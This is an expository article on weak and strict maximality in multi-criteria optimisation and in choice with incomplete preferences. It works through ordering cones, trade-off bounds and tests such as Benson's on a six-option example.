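# Weak and strict maximality in multi-criteria optimisation and in choice with incomplete preferences

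## Choosing when several utilities disagree

Multi-criteria optimisation studies problems in which someone wants several quantities to be as large as possible at once, and usually no single option maximises all of them. Economists and philosophers reach the same problem when they model a decision-maker with incomplete preferences, who, for some pairs of options, neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Such a person often chooses as if they had several utility functions (numerical scales of how good each option is) and no rate of exchange between them. There may then be no best option, and the usual fallback is a maximal one, meaning an option that no available alternative improves on.

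An option is weakly maximal if no available alternative raises every utility. It is maximal in the strict sense if no available alternative raises at least one utility without lowering any, a condition that fewer options may meet.

Most of the argument can run on one small example, with six options and a decision-maker who holds two utilities, u₁ and u₂.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
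| u₁ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| u₂ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This decision-maker has no exchange rate between u₁ and u₂, and so cannot choose by adding the rows. Someone who knew that a point of u₁ is worth exactly a point of u₂ could add them and would choose B, which totals 6 while every other option totals at most 5.

### Preference, indifference and indecision

A preference relation x ≽ y holds when the decision-maker considers x at least as good as y. Theorists usually assume that every option is at least as good as itself and that the relation is transitive, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) defines the other notions from this relation in the standard way. The decision-maker strictly prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, is indifferent if both hold, and is indecisive if neither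 does. Preferences are complete when the decision-maker is never indecisive.

The six options form fifteen pairs. In nine of them, including A–B, each option is ahead on one utility, and the decision-maker is indecisive. In two pairs, B–E and D–E, one option is ahead on both utilities and is strictly preferred however we define an improvement. The other four (A–E, A–F, B–D and C–E) tie on one utility and differ on the other, so the preference depends on whether an option must be ahead on both utilities to count as better. For example, B and D both have 3 on u₁, but B has 3 on u₂ and D has 2. Most people would call B better. But if the decision-maker counts x as at least as good as y only when both utilities are higher at x or both are equal, then B and D are an indecisive pair. This rule also meets the two conditions above.

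Indecision is different from indifference, as a small sweetening of one option shows. Raising both of B's utilities to 3.1 gives an option B⁺ that is better than B under either rule. If the decision-maker were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity they would have to prefer B⁺ to A. They don't, because A still has 4 on u₁ against 3.1 for B⁺. Equal increases to both of B's utilities would have to reach a full point, taking B to (4, 4), before A stopped being better on u₁.

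Gray's lecture slides on rational choice, *Optimization and Maximization*, give a starker example in which the options are saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a somewhat larger sum. Someone can be indecisive between saving the life and winning either prize, yet still prefer the larger prize to the smaller. Indecision is therefore not transitive, unlike indifference.

Economists have commonly held that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006) disputed this in *Indifference or indecisiveness*. They relaxed the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, the usual consistency condition on choices from different menus, and showed that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Sweetening B to B⁺ suggests how. If someone sometimes picks A and sometimes B when offered those two, and B⁺ is then added to the menu, an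 indifferent chooser should stop picking both A and B, while an indecisive one stops picking B but may well go on picking A.

The same three options illustrate a standard objection to incomplete preferences. A person holding B⁺ has no preference against swapping it for A, and then none against swapping A for B, so two swaps they do not object to leave them with less on both utilities than they started with. The objection applies to someone who considers each swap in isolation. Someone who refuses any option worse than one they have already given up never makes the second swap, and they can follow that policy without ever deciding between A and B. The drawback is that what they will accept depends on what they held before.

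### Utility vectors and lotteries

An option's utility vector lists the values that the utility functions give it, so A's utility vector is (4, 1). The utility vectors of all available options form the outcome set, Y. Here Y is six points in a plane, where u₁ increases to the right and u₂ increases upward. Most of the questions about choice that follow are about the positions of these points.

Randomising makes more utility vectors available. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the options' utilities. A fair coin toss between A and C has expected utility ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5 on u₁ and ½·1 + ½·4 = 2.5 on u₂, and none of the six options has the vector (2.5, 2.5).

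A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Y is not convex because it does not contain the midpoint between A and C. The convex hull of Y is the smallest convex set that contains Y, and it consists of exactly the expected utility vectors of lotteries over the six options. It is a pentagon with corners at A, B, C, E and F, and D lies inside it. We distinguish Y from its hull because it matters, especially for D, whether the decision-maker is allowed to choose by lottery.

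### Best options and maximal options

With complete preferences, choosing well means choosing a best option, one at least as good as every other. Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls such an option optimal. He calls an option maximal if the chooser prefers no available option to it. If the chooser is indecisive between the only two options, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

A best option is always maximal, but the converse requires complete preferences. If the chooser can compare every pair and does not prefer y to x, then x must be at least as good as y. Without completeness, this does not follow. A best option among the six would need at least 4 on u₁ to match A and F, and at least 4 on u₂ to match C, and no option has both. B is still maximal under either definition of improvement, since no other option has at least 3 on both utilities. E is not maximal, because B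 is higher on both.

Maximal options also exist much more often. Starting from any option, a decision-maker can repeatedly move to one they strictly prefer. Because strict preference is transitive, they never return to an option they have left, so with six options they must stop within five moves, and the option where they stop is maximal. With infinitely many options the moves may never end, for example when utilities come arbitrarily close to 5 without reaching it. Guaranteeing a maximal option then takes further conditions, typically that the set of options is compact and the preferences are continuous.

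Sen argues that a merely maximal choice need not be second-rate or a sign that the chooser stopped thinking too early. In his example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would murder a thousand people somewhere else. Even after reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may neither rank one attack above the other nor judge them equally bad. He can still rank many other pairs, and would let Nineveh be destroyed rather than the whole of Syria. If x and y are the two attacks, "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" are both false rather than undecided. Anyone who insists that one of these statements must be true needs to give a reason, and Sen does not accept the convenience of a complete ranking as one, since that begs the question.

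He separates this from tentative incompleteness, where more information or thought would settle the matter but the choice must be made before then. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. One stack probably was better, but the ass should have eaten from either.

Few people would disagree about the ass. Ashraf's case is more open to dispute, because a critic can say that Ashraf has not found the answer yet, and his own sense of being finished would not prove the critic wrong. But who is right makes little difference to the choice. In both cases the chooser must act without a ranking of the pair, and is left to take a maximal option.

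### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes two reasons why a decision-maker can have several utilities, indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs.

When tastes are unsettled, the outcomes themselves are hard to compare. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of a two-member committee, where u₁ and u₂ could be the members' utilities. A single person can be in the same position. Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, has the opposite preference when the chances are reversed, and is unwilling to say at what odds in between the two would be equally good. Two utilities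 can represent these preferences. Both assign 0 to coffee and 1 to tea, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. The lottery's expected utility is then the chance of tea. Cocoa is better on both scales when that chance is below 40%, the lottery is better on both when it is above 60%, and the person is indecisive in between.

Where beliefs are unsettled, the decision-maker knows what each outcome is worth but not how likely it is. The best-known treatment is Bewley's model of Knightian uncertainty, which has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Suppose a farmer has two forecasts and no grounds for choosing between them, one with an 80% chance of a wet year and the other with a 20% chance. One crop is worth 5 to her in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, so its expected utility is 4 under the wetter forecast and 1 under the drier. A hardier crop is worth 3 in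 any weather. A third is worth nothing in a wet year and 5 in a dry one, so its expected utilities are 1 and 4. These crops correspond to A, B and C, although the farmer's tastes are settled. Adding all the forecasts between 20% and 80% would not change which crops are at least as good as which others, because expected utility at an intermediate forecast is a weighted average of the values at the two ends.

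A person can be undecided about both probabilities and utilities. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) represents such preferences by a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. Each pair contributes one expected utility to the vector, so a farmer with two forecasts and two scales of value might need four.

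### How two lines of work met

Pascual-Acosta and colleagues (1999) trace the solution concept of vector optimisation to the economist Vilfredo Pareto in 1896, and date the serious effort to find such solutions from 1951. That effort arose from the problem of planning where no market supplies prices. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, mentions the routing of empty railway cars and the allocation problems of the US Air Force. He called an attainable set of commodity flows efficient if no other attainable set has every flow at least as large and at least one larger. Kuhn and Tucker (1951), in *Nonlinear Programming*, took this idea from Koopmans and posed the "vector maximum problem", which is to find a point satisfying the constraints such that no other gives a different vector that is at least as large in every component, and therefore larger in at least one. Both papers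 thus rule out a point if another feasible point improves one component without lowering any other.

Utility theorists were slower to adopt vectors, although the idea was there at the start. In the 1944 book that founded modern expected utility theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They remarked that a theory that did not assume this ability would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not pursue it. In 1962, Aumann guessed that they had in mind a mapping from lotteries to vectors, but he could not see how to work it out. He looked instead for a single utility function that agrees with the decision-maker's preferences wherever there are any.

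In the example, the sum u₁ + u₂ is such a function, and maximising it yields B, which is maximal. But the sum also ranks B above A, although the decision-maker has no preference between them. The original preferences can't be recovered from the sum, and maximising it alone doesn't find the other maximal options. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated, but true when a finite number of linear functions defines the preference order, as two expected utilities do here. Aumann published a further corrigendum in 2019.

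In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2002) use a set of utility functions, so each lottery has a vector of expected utilities. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. They note that this connects expected utility theory to multi-objective decision making. Evren explains that, under their representation, a lottery is maximal if and only if its utility vector is maximal, in Koopmans's sense, among the vectors of the available lotteries. But Evren's theorem is about a different kind of preference, in which one lottery is strictly preferred to another only if its expected utility is higher on every function. A decision-maker with this kind of preference and utility functions u₁ and u₂ does not prefer B to D.

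## Set up the utilities and the ordering cone

Whether a decision-maker prefers B to D depends on how they regard the change (0, 1), which leaves u₁ unchanged and raises u₂ by one. The comparison between any two options likewise depends only on the difference between their utility vectors. The ordering cone K is the set of changes that the decision-maker considers at least as good as no change. An option with utility vector w is therefore at least as good as one with utility vector v if w − v lies in K.

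A cone can represent a strict preference only if a change that is an improvement from one starting point is an improvement from every other, at any scale. Gorokhovik (2024), in *Internal structure and analytical representation of compatible preference relations*, requires that adding the same vector to both options, or multiplying both by the same positive number, leave the preference between them unchanged. Every transitive strict preference that meets both conditions corresponds to exactly one convex cone of improvements.

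A set of vectors is a cone if it contains every positive multiple of each of its members, and a cone is convex if it also contains the sum of any two members. So if losing one point of u₁ to gain two of u₂ is acceptable, losing ten to gain twenty must be acceptable, and if two changes are each acceptable, making both must be acceptable. Convexity makes the order transitive, because w − u is the sum of w − v and v − u. K also contains the zero vector, so every option is at least as good as itself.

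Scaling is the more doubtful property. Someone may give up an hour's sleep for two hours with friends but refuse to give up eight hours for sixteen. Korkmaz, Yıldırım and colleagues (2024), in *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits*, call it a strong assumption that each application has to justify. They consider it well justified, for example, in a financial market where transaction costs are a fixed proportion of the volume traded.

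Two more properties matter for maximality. K is pointed if it contains no nonzero vector together with its negative. K is solid if its interior is nonempty, meaning that it contains some vector along with every vector sufficiently close to it. Strict maximality rules out all nonzero changes in K, while weak maximality rules out only those in its interior, so the two can disagree only about changes on the boundary of K, such as (0, 1) under the default cone.

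### The default cone

By default, K contains every vector with no negative component. With two utilities this is the upper right quarter of the plane, which is pointed and solid. It contains (0, 1) and (3, 0.5) but not (−0.01, 1000), because no gain on u₂ makes up for any loss on u₁.

Excluding (−0.01, 1000) from K doesn't mean that the decision-maker gives u₁ extreme importance, because the reverse change, (0.01, −1000), isn't in K either. They are indecisive between making the change and staying put, as they would be about any other exchange of one utility for the other. The default cone contains no exchange rate, so it doesn't depend on the units. If we multiply every option's u₂ by 1000, every difference keeps its sign and the order stays the same, whereas a cone built on an exchange rate would have to change with the units.

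However, the default cone leaves many comparisons undecided, and their share grows as utilities are added. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, point out that with six criteria the cone fills only 1/64 of the space. Changes for the worse fill another 1/64, so the decision-maker has no preference about the changes in the remaining 97% or so.

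### Building a cone from a view about trade-offs

Most people who cannot name an exchange rate can still rule some out. Turning that into a cone takes four steps:

1. Write every utility so that more is better, and fix its units.
2. Ask the decision-maker for bounds on the exchange rate between each pair of utilities.
3. Write each bound as an inequality on the change z = (z₁, z₂), and let K be the set of changes that satisfy all of them.
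4. Check K for faults, and ask the decision-maker about a few of the comparisons it produces.

Yu and Leitmann asked for bounds on the ratio of two weights because, they wrote, it is very difficult to fix the ratio correctly in advance, but a person can often bound it from experience or judgement. In their example, the weight on the second criterion is between one and three times the weight on the first.

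Suppose our decision-maker says that neither utility weighs more than twice the other. The extreme weightings this allows are 2 on u₁ with 1 on u₂, and 1 on u₁ with 2 on u₂. A change does not lower the weighted total at either extreme if

2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 0,

and K is the set of changes that satisfy both inequalities. Every other weighting they allow is a mixture of the two extremes, up to scale, so it adds no further restriction. K is a wedge with edges along (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and its angle is about 143 degrees, compared with 90 for the default cone.

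Wiecek (2007), in *Advances in Cone-Based Preference Modeling for Decision Making with Multiple Criteria*, constructs such cones by asking for the most the decision-maker would give up on criterion i to gain one unit of criterion j, which she calls the allowable tradeoff aᵢⱼ. This question may be easier to answer than one about weights, since it concerns amounts. With two criteria the inequalities are z₁ + a₁₂z₂ ≥ 0 and a₂₁z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, and answering "half a point" both times gives the K above. If any criterion may fall, provided that all the others rise, Wiecek's construction needs m(m − 1) inequalities for m criteria, or six for three criteria.

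### Comparing the transformed vectors

We can avoid working with the wedge directly by giving each option two new scores, one for each inequality.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u₁, u₂) | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| (2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂) | (9, 6) | (9, 9) | (6, 9) | (8, 7) | (3, 3) | (8, 4) |

Comparing the transformed vectors component by component is the same as comparing the originals by K. For example, the change from A to B is (−1, 2). Substituting it into the two inequalities gives 2·(−1) + 2 = 0 and −1 + 2·2 = 3, so it lies in K and B is at least as good as A. Subtracting A's transformed vector from B's also gives (0, 3), because both scores are linear. In general, if M is the matrix whose rows hold the coefficients of the inequalities, w − v lies in K exactly when M(w − v) has no negative component, which is when Mw is at least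 as large as Mv in every component. Any method designed for the default cone therefore also works here once it has the transformed vectors.

Of the nine pairs the decision-maker was indecisive about, only A–C, A–D, C–D and C–F remain. The view about weights has settled the other five, placing B above A, C and F; D above F; and F above E.

Enlarging the cone also changes which pairs tie. B and D no longer tie, and B leads by 9 to 8 and by 9 to 7 on the new scores, because (0, 1) now lies in the interior of K. The other three pairs that tied on one utility (A–E, A–F and C–E) no longer tie, for the same reason. But A–B, B–C and D–F now tie on one of the new scores, since each of these pairs involves an exchange at exactly two for one. The question of what to do about boundary cases remains, but it now concerns exchanges at the limit of what the decision-maker would accept rather than changes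 that leave one utility alone.

Korkmaz and colleagues use a cone wider than the default to choose reactor settings for a chemical reaction. They want a high yield for the reactor's size and running time, and little waste per unit of product. A design with slightly less yield and far less waste than another is a sensible choice, but the default cone cannot rank it higher. With the wider cone, some designs that were maximal under the default are no longer maximal.

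### The dual cone

The dual cone of K contains the weight vectors under which no element of K has a negative weighted total. For the default cone, these are all the weight vectors with no negative component, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), which ignore one utility. For the larger K, they are the combinations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) with non-negative coefficients, which are the weightings in which neither utility counts for more than twice the other. The dual cone is thus the set of weights the decision-maker accepts, and one option is at least as good as another when its weighted total is at least as high under all of them.

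*MOCVXPY* (Salomon, Dörfler and Löhne, 2025), a paper on a software library for vector optimisation, gives the general rules for cones defined by finitely many inequalities. The rows of coefficients generate the dual cone, and the dual of the dual cone is K. A decision-maker can therefore describe either the changes they would accept or the weights they consider reasonable, since each determines the other. A larger K always means a smaller range of weights.

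Weuste and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones*, use a family of cones that makes the relationship easy to see. With two utilities the inequalities are z₁ + γz₂ ≥ 0 and γz₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, for γ between 0 and 1. The cone is the default one at γ = 0 and the K above at γ = ½. At γ = 1 both inequalities become z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, so only equal weights are admissible and the preference is complete. They use the family to measure how well one outcome can represent others when there are too many to show a decision-maker. The family also shows how strong a view about the weights each comparison needs. B becomes at least as good as F at γ = ⅓, when neither utility can weigh more than three times the other, and at least as good as A only at γ = ½.

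### Domination structures and later cones

Wiecek credits P. L. Yu's 1974 work with the use of convex cones to model a decision-maker's preferences. In the same year, Yu and Leitmann called a direction d a domination factor for an outcome y if the decision-maker prefers y to every outcome reached by moving from y along d, however far. A domination structure assigns to each outcome the set of its domination factors, together with zero. These directions lead to worse outcomes, so Yu and Leitmann's cones are the negatives of the ones used here. Wiecek calls cones of worsening directions domination cones and cones of improving directions preference cones.

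Yu and Leitmann argued that the model should fit the problem, and they thought the usual methods fitted the decision-maker badly. The default cone left out information the decision-maker had, while methods that produced a single answer, such as fixing the weights, required information the decision-maker didn't have.

A domination structure can use different cones at different points, so someone who rejects the scaling assumption can still use one. In Wiecek's example, a small improvement in a criterion that is doing badly may justify losses on criteria that are doing well, but once that criterion is doing well, the same improvement may not justify any loss elsewhere. Weuste and Stiglmayr note that when the cone varies, the resulting order is in general no longer transitive.

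Cones can also represent judgements that involve no numerical trade-off. In ordinal optimisation, the parts of a solution fall into ranked categories without numerical values. Suppose one walking route has five safe segments and one unsafe one, and another has three of each. Someone who only wants as few segments of each kind as possible cannot compare the routes, even though replacing an unsafe segment with a safe one is clearly an improvement. The ordinal cone that Weuste and Stiglmayr describe counts such a replacement as an improvement. Its transformed scores are the total number of segments, which is six for both routes, and the number of unsafe segments, which is one for the first route and three for the second, so the first route is better.

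### Faults and how they show

**Contradictory trade-offs.** Suppose the decision-maker would give up two points of u₁ for one of u₂, and also two points of u₂ for one of u₁. Making both changes, (−2, 1) and (1, −2), loses a point on each utility, so these answers cannot belong to a sensible preference. You can't see the problem in the inequalities. With a₁₂ = a₂₁ = 2, Wiecek's formulas produce z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 0 and 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0, which is the same K as before, and this K contains neither of the exchanges the decision-maker would accept. The answers therefore have to be checked before the formulas are applied. Wiecek's result requires the product a₁₂a₂₁ to be at most 1, and with two criteria the cone is pointed if the product is below 1.

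**A cone that is not pointed.** If the product is exactly 1, as with one-for-one exchanges in both directions, K is the half-plane z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0. It contains both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the decision-maker comes out as indifferent among A, C and D, which have different utility vectors but all total 5. A sign of this fault is that options with different utility vectors have the same transformed vector, here (5, 5). In general, K is pointed exactly when the rank of the matrix M (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of utilities.

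If the decision-maker really is indifferent to one-for-one trades, the cone is correct, but the definition of maximality needs care. Suppose B, with its total of 6, is no longer available. A, C and D now share the highest total, but adding a non-zero element of K to any one of them can give either of the others, so none of them is K-maximal. In the transformed problem all three are maximal. This mismatch is why Weuste and Stiglmayr require full rank before treating the two problems as equivalent. The usual remedy is to count a change as an improvement only if K contains it but not its negative. Wiecek reports that, for weak maximality, the equivalence holds whether or not the cone is pointed.

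**A cone with no interior.** If a committee of two accepts only changes that raise both members' utilities by the same amount, K is the ray of non-negative multiples of (1, 1), which is convex and pointed but has no interior. Weak maximality rules out an option only if a change in the interior of K leads from it to another available option, so here it rules out nothing. Even E is weakly maximal, although B gives each member exactly two more points. Salomon and colleagues define weak maximality only for solid cones.

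The cone K is not solid if two of its defining inequalities amount to an equation, as z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ − z₁ ≥ 0 do. Its dual cone then contains both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the dual is not pointed. A solid cone always has a pointed dual, as Khazayel, Günther and Tammer (2019) note in *On the intrinsic core of convex cones in real linear spaces*. With finitely many utilities, K is always solid if it contains the default cone.

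The repair is to replace the interior with the intrinsic core, the set of vectors in K from which one can move a little way in any direction within the smallest linear space containing K without leaving K. For the committee, that space is a line, and the intrinsic core is the whole ray except zero. Weak maximality defined with the intrinsic core excludes E again. When K is solid, the intrinsic core equals the interior, so the definition is unchanged.

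According to Gorokhovik's *Infinite-dimensional Convex Cones* (2024), a vector z in K belongs to the intrinsic core if, for every y in K, we can subtract some positive multiple of y from z and remain in K. In the default cone, (1, 3) belongs to the intrinsic core, but (0, 1) does not, because subtracting any positive multiple of (1, 0) makes its first component negative.

**Infinitely many utilities.** If finitely many utilities define the ordering cone, its intrinsic core is never empty. A finite list can often replace an infinite one without changing the cone. For example, two inequalities define the cone of the farmer who entertains every forecast between 20% and 80%. When no finite list is enough, the intrinsic core may be empty. Khazayel and colleagues mention optimal control, where outcomes are functions and the natural cones may have no interior.

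Suppose there are infinitely many future years, with one utility for each, and each available change affects only finitely many of them. Under the default cone, any improvement z leaves some year untouched. Adding a point in that year alone is also an improvement, but subtracting any positive multiple of it from z makes that year's component negative. Every z therefore fails the test, and the intrinsic core is empty. Gorokhovik uses this construction to show that every infinite-dimensional space has a convex cone with an empty intrinsic core. Weak maximality then excludes nothing, even after the repair, while strict maximality still works because its definition doesn't use an interior.

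If changes can affect every year and are bounded in size, the default cone K does have an interior, which contains a gain of one point in every year. A gain of 1 in the first year, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on also raises every utility, but it lies on the boundary of K, because subtracting any fixed positive amount from every year eventually makes a component negative. With finitely many utilities, a change raises all of them exactly when it lies in the interior of K. With infinitely many, the two conditions can differ, so anyone who uses weak maximality has to say which one they mean.

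## Test whether an option is maximal or weakly maximal

Whether an option is maximal or weakly maximal depends on where its utility vector lies relative to the other available vectors. Let y be the utility vector of the option being tested, and let y + K be the set of all vectors y + z with z in K, which are the vectors at least as good as y. Under the default cone, this set is the quarter-plane above and to the right of y, including its edges. The set y + int K, where int K is the interior of K, is the same region without its edges.

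- y is **K-maximal** if (y + K) ∩ Y = {y}, so that y + K contains no available vector except y itself.
- y is **weakly K-maximal** if (y + int K) ∩ Y = ∅, so that y + int K contains no available vector at all.

An option is maximal or weakly maximal when its utility vector is. These terms follow Rudloff and Ulus's work on incomplete preferences.

For D, with vector y = (3, 2), the region y + K contains every vector with u₁ at least 3 and u₂ at least 2. B is in this region, at (3, 3), so D is not maximal. But B lies on the left edge, and no available vector lies in the region's interior, so D is weakly maximal.

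### When the cone is not pointed

Under the half-plane cone z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0 from the previous section, with B unavailable, the definition of K-maximal above rejects A, C and D, although the decision-maker is indifferent among them and likes nothing better. NTNU's *Vector Programming*, a set of lecture notes, uses a condition that also covers this case:

(y + K) ∩ Y ⊆ y − K.

In words, y must be at least as good as every available vector that is at least as good as y. A, C and D all meet this condition. When K is pointed, y is the only vector in both y + K and y − K, so the condition reduces to the simpler one. The definition of weakly K-maximal needs no change.

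### Why every maximal option is weakly maximal

Suppose y is K-maximal, and suppose that some available vector w nevertheless lies in y + int K.

1. Since int K is part of K, w is at least as good as y. Because y is maximal, y must also be at least as good as w, so y − w lies in K.
2. An interior vector of K plus any member of K is again an interior vector. Adding w − y to y − w gives zero, so zero lies in the interior of K.
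3. K then contains every sufficiently short vector in every direction. As a cone, it also contains all their multiples, so K is the whole space.

If K is not the whole space, no such w exists, so y is weakly K-maximal. If K is the whole space, it represents indifference between all options. Every option is then maximal, but none is weakly maximal, because y + int K contains y.

In *Vector Optimization*, Luc (1999) defines weak maximality as ordinary maximality under a smaller cone, which consists of zero and the interior of K. He also proves that enlarging a cone never adds maximal options if the larger cone is pointed. If it is not pointed, enlarging the cone can add them. Suppose someone accepts giving up u₂ for an equal gain in u₁, but accepts no other change. Between A and C, only A is maximal, because moving from C to A is the change (3, −3). If they also accept the reverse exchange,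 they are indifferent between A and C, and C becomes maximal too.

### The six options

For each option y, the table lists the other options in y + K and in y + int K. The wider cone is the one from the previous section, under which neither utility has more than twice the weight of the other.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default cone: others in y + K | none | none | none | B | A, B, C, D | A |
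| Default cone: others in y + int K | none | none | none | none | B, D | none |
| **Result** | maximal | maximal | maximal | weakly maximal only | neither | weakly maximal only |
| Wider cone: others in y + K | B | none | B | B | A, B, C, D, F | A, B, D |
| Wider cone: others in y + int K | none | none | none | B | A, B, C, D, F | A, B |
| **Result** | weakly maximal only | maximal | weakly maximal only | neither | neither | neither |

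For the wider cone, the entries come from the transformed scores 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂. One option lies in another's y + K if neither of its transformed scores is lower, and in the other's y + int K if both are higher. Salomon and colleagues state the general rule that strict inequalities describe the interior whenever the dual cone is pointed and none of the inequalities is empty.

B is the only maximal option under the wider cone. A ties with B at 9 on the score 2u₁ + u₂, and C ties with B at 9 on u₁ + 2u₂. A and C are weakly maximal only because of these ties, which occur at the most extreme weights the decision-maker accepts. D no longer ties with B, so it is no longer even weakly maximal.

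The test for the default cone can also be drawn by shading every point of the plane that some available option matches or exceeds on both utilities. The upper right border of the shaded area is a staircase, with the maximal options C, B and A at its outer corners. D lies on the vertical stretch below B, F lies on the one below A, and E is inside. As Rudloff and Ulus note, the weakly maximal points of a closed set of this kind are exactly its boundary points.

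### Filtering a long list

Checking every pair is easy with six options, but the work grows with the square of the number of options. *A class of weighted Tchebycheff preference relations and multi-objective optimization* (Tan, Zhao and Xia, 2025) mentions a power-system reliability problem with over 1.03 million weakly maximal points. Those points alone form more than 500 billion pairs.

The NTNU notes describe a filter, the Jahn–Graef–Younes method, that can need far fewer comparisons. The first pass goes through the list and keeps an option only if no option kept so far is at least as good. Going from A to F, it keeps only A, B and C. But going from F to A, it keeps all six, because each inferior option comes up before anything that improves on it. A second pass therefore applies the same rule to the kept options in the opposite direction, which leaves A, B and C. The notes prove that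 the two passes always find exactly the maximal options of a finite list when the cone is pointed.

We can then find the weakly maximal options by comparing the others with only the maximal options, A, B and C. In a finite set, every option that isn't maximal has a maximal option at least as good as it. So if any option is higher than E on both utilities, some maximal option is too.

### Two tests for larger sets

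When there are too many options to list, or infinitely many, we can turn each definition into a problem of maximising a single number.

**Weak maximality.** The smallest gain of an available option x over the candidate is the minimum over i of uᵢ(x) − yᵢ. The candidate is weakly maximal if and only if the largest value of this smallest gain over all x is zero.

The answer can't be negative, because comparing the candidate with itself gives zero. It is positive exactly when some option is higher than the candidate on every utility. *New merit functions for multiobjective optimization and their properties* (Tanabe, Fukuda and Yamashita, 2020) proves this and uses the answer to measure how far an option is from being weakly maximal.

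**Strict maximality.** Benson's test, from Benson's *Existence of efficient solutions for vector maximization problems* (1978), maximises the sum of the gains uᵢ(x) − yᵢ over the options x with uᵢ(x) ≥ yᵢ for every i. The candidate is maximal if and only if this maximum is zero, since a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are.

Here are both tests applied to D and E. A dash marks an option that Benson's test leaves out because it has a negative gain.

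| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains over D | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Smallest gain | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of gains | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Gains over E | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Smallest gain | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of gains | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |

For D, the largest minimum gain is 0 and the largest sum of gains is 1, so D is weakly maximal but not maximal. For E, these values are 2 and 4, so E is neither.

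The restriction to non-negative gains is necessary because, without it, B's gains over A, (−1, 2), would sum to 1 and A would wrongly fail. We could weight the gains differently, but every weight must be positive. If u₂ had zero weight, D would wrongly pass.

When a candidate fails Benson's test, the option with the largest sum of gains is a maximal replacement for it, because anything that improved on that option would also have no negative gain over the candidate and would have a larger sum. Here B replaces both D and E. The weak test guarantees only a weakly maximal option, and for D, both B and D itself reach the test's best value.

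If the sum has no upper limit, the candidate fails. According to *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (2019), the problem then has no properly maximal option, meaning a maximal option with bounded trade-offs.

Ehrgott (2007), in *Multiobjective Optimization Theory*, presents an alternative test by Chankong and Haimes. It maximises each utility in turn, requiring the others to be at least as high as at the candidate. The candidate is maximal if and only if it is an optimal solution of every one of these problems. D solves the problem of maximising u₁, because no option with u₂ of at least 2 has u₁ above 3. It doesn't solve the problem of maximising u₂, because B also has u₁ of 3 and has a higher u₂. Solving one problem guarantees only that an option is weakly maximal, so showing that it is maximal requires checking all of them.

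For other cones defined by finitely many inequalities, we run both tests on the transformed scores. Under the wider cone, A scores (9, 6) and B scores (9, 9), so B's gains over A are (0, 3). No option's smallest gain over A is positive, but B's gains sum to 3, so A is weakly maximal but not maximal. Benson's test also works unchanged when the cone isn't pointed, because options between which the decision-maker is indifferent have the same transformed scores, so the gains between them sum to zero.

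### Rounding and local searches

A computer rarely returns exactly zero, so in practice we accept an answer below some small tolerance. Salomon and colleagues define a version of maximality with a tolerance ε. For utilities, it accepts a candidate unless some option raises every utility by at least ε and at least one by more than ε. E passes if ε is 2 or more. D passes for every positive ε because no option raises both of its utilities. Reducing the tolerance therefore never rules out D, even though B is better. An option passes at every positive tolerance exactly when it is weakly maximal.

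Tiny errors in the utilities can change the answer to Benson's test a lot. If we record D's u₁ as 3.001 instead of 3, B no longer qualifies for the comparison, and the answer drops from 1 to 0. The answer to the weak test, by contrast, can change by no more than the error in the candidate's utilities.

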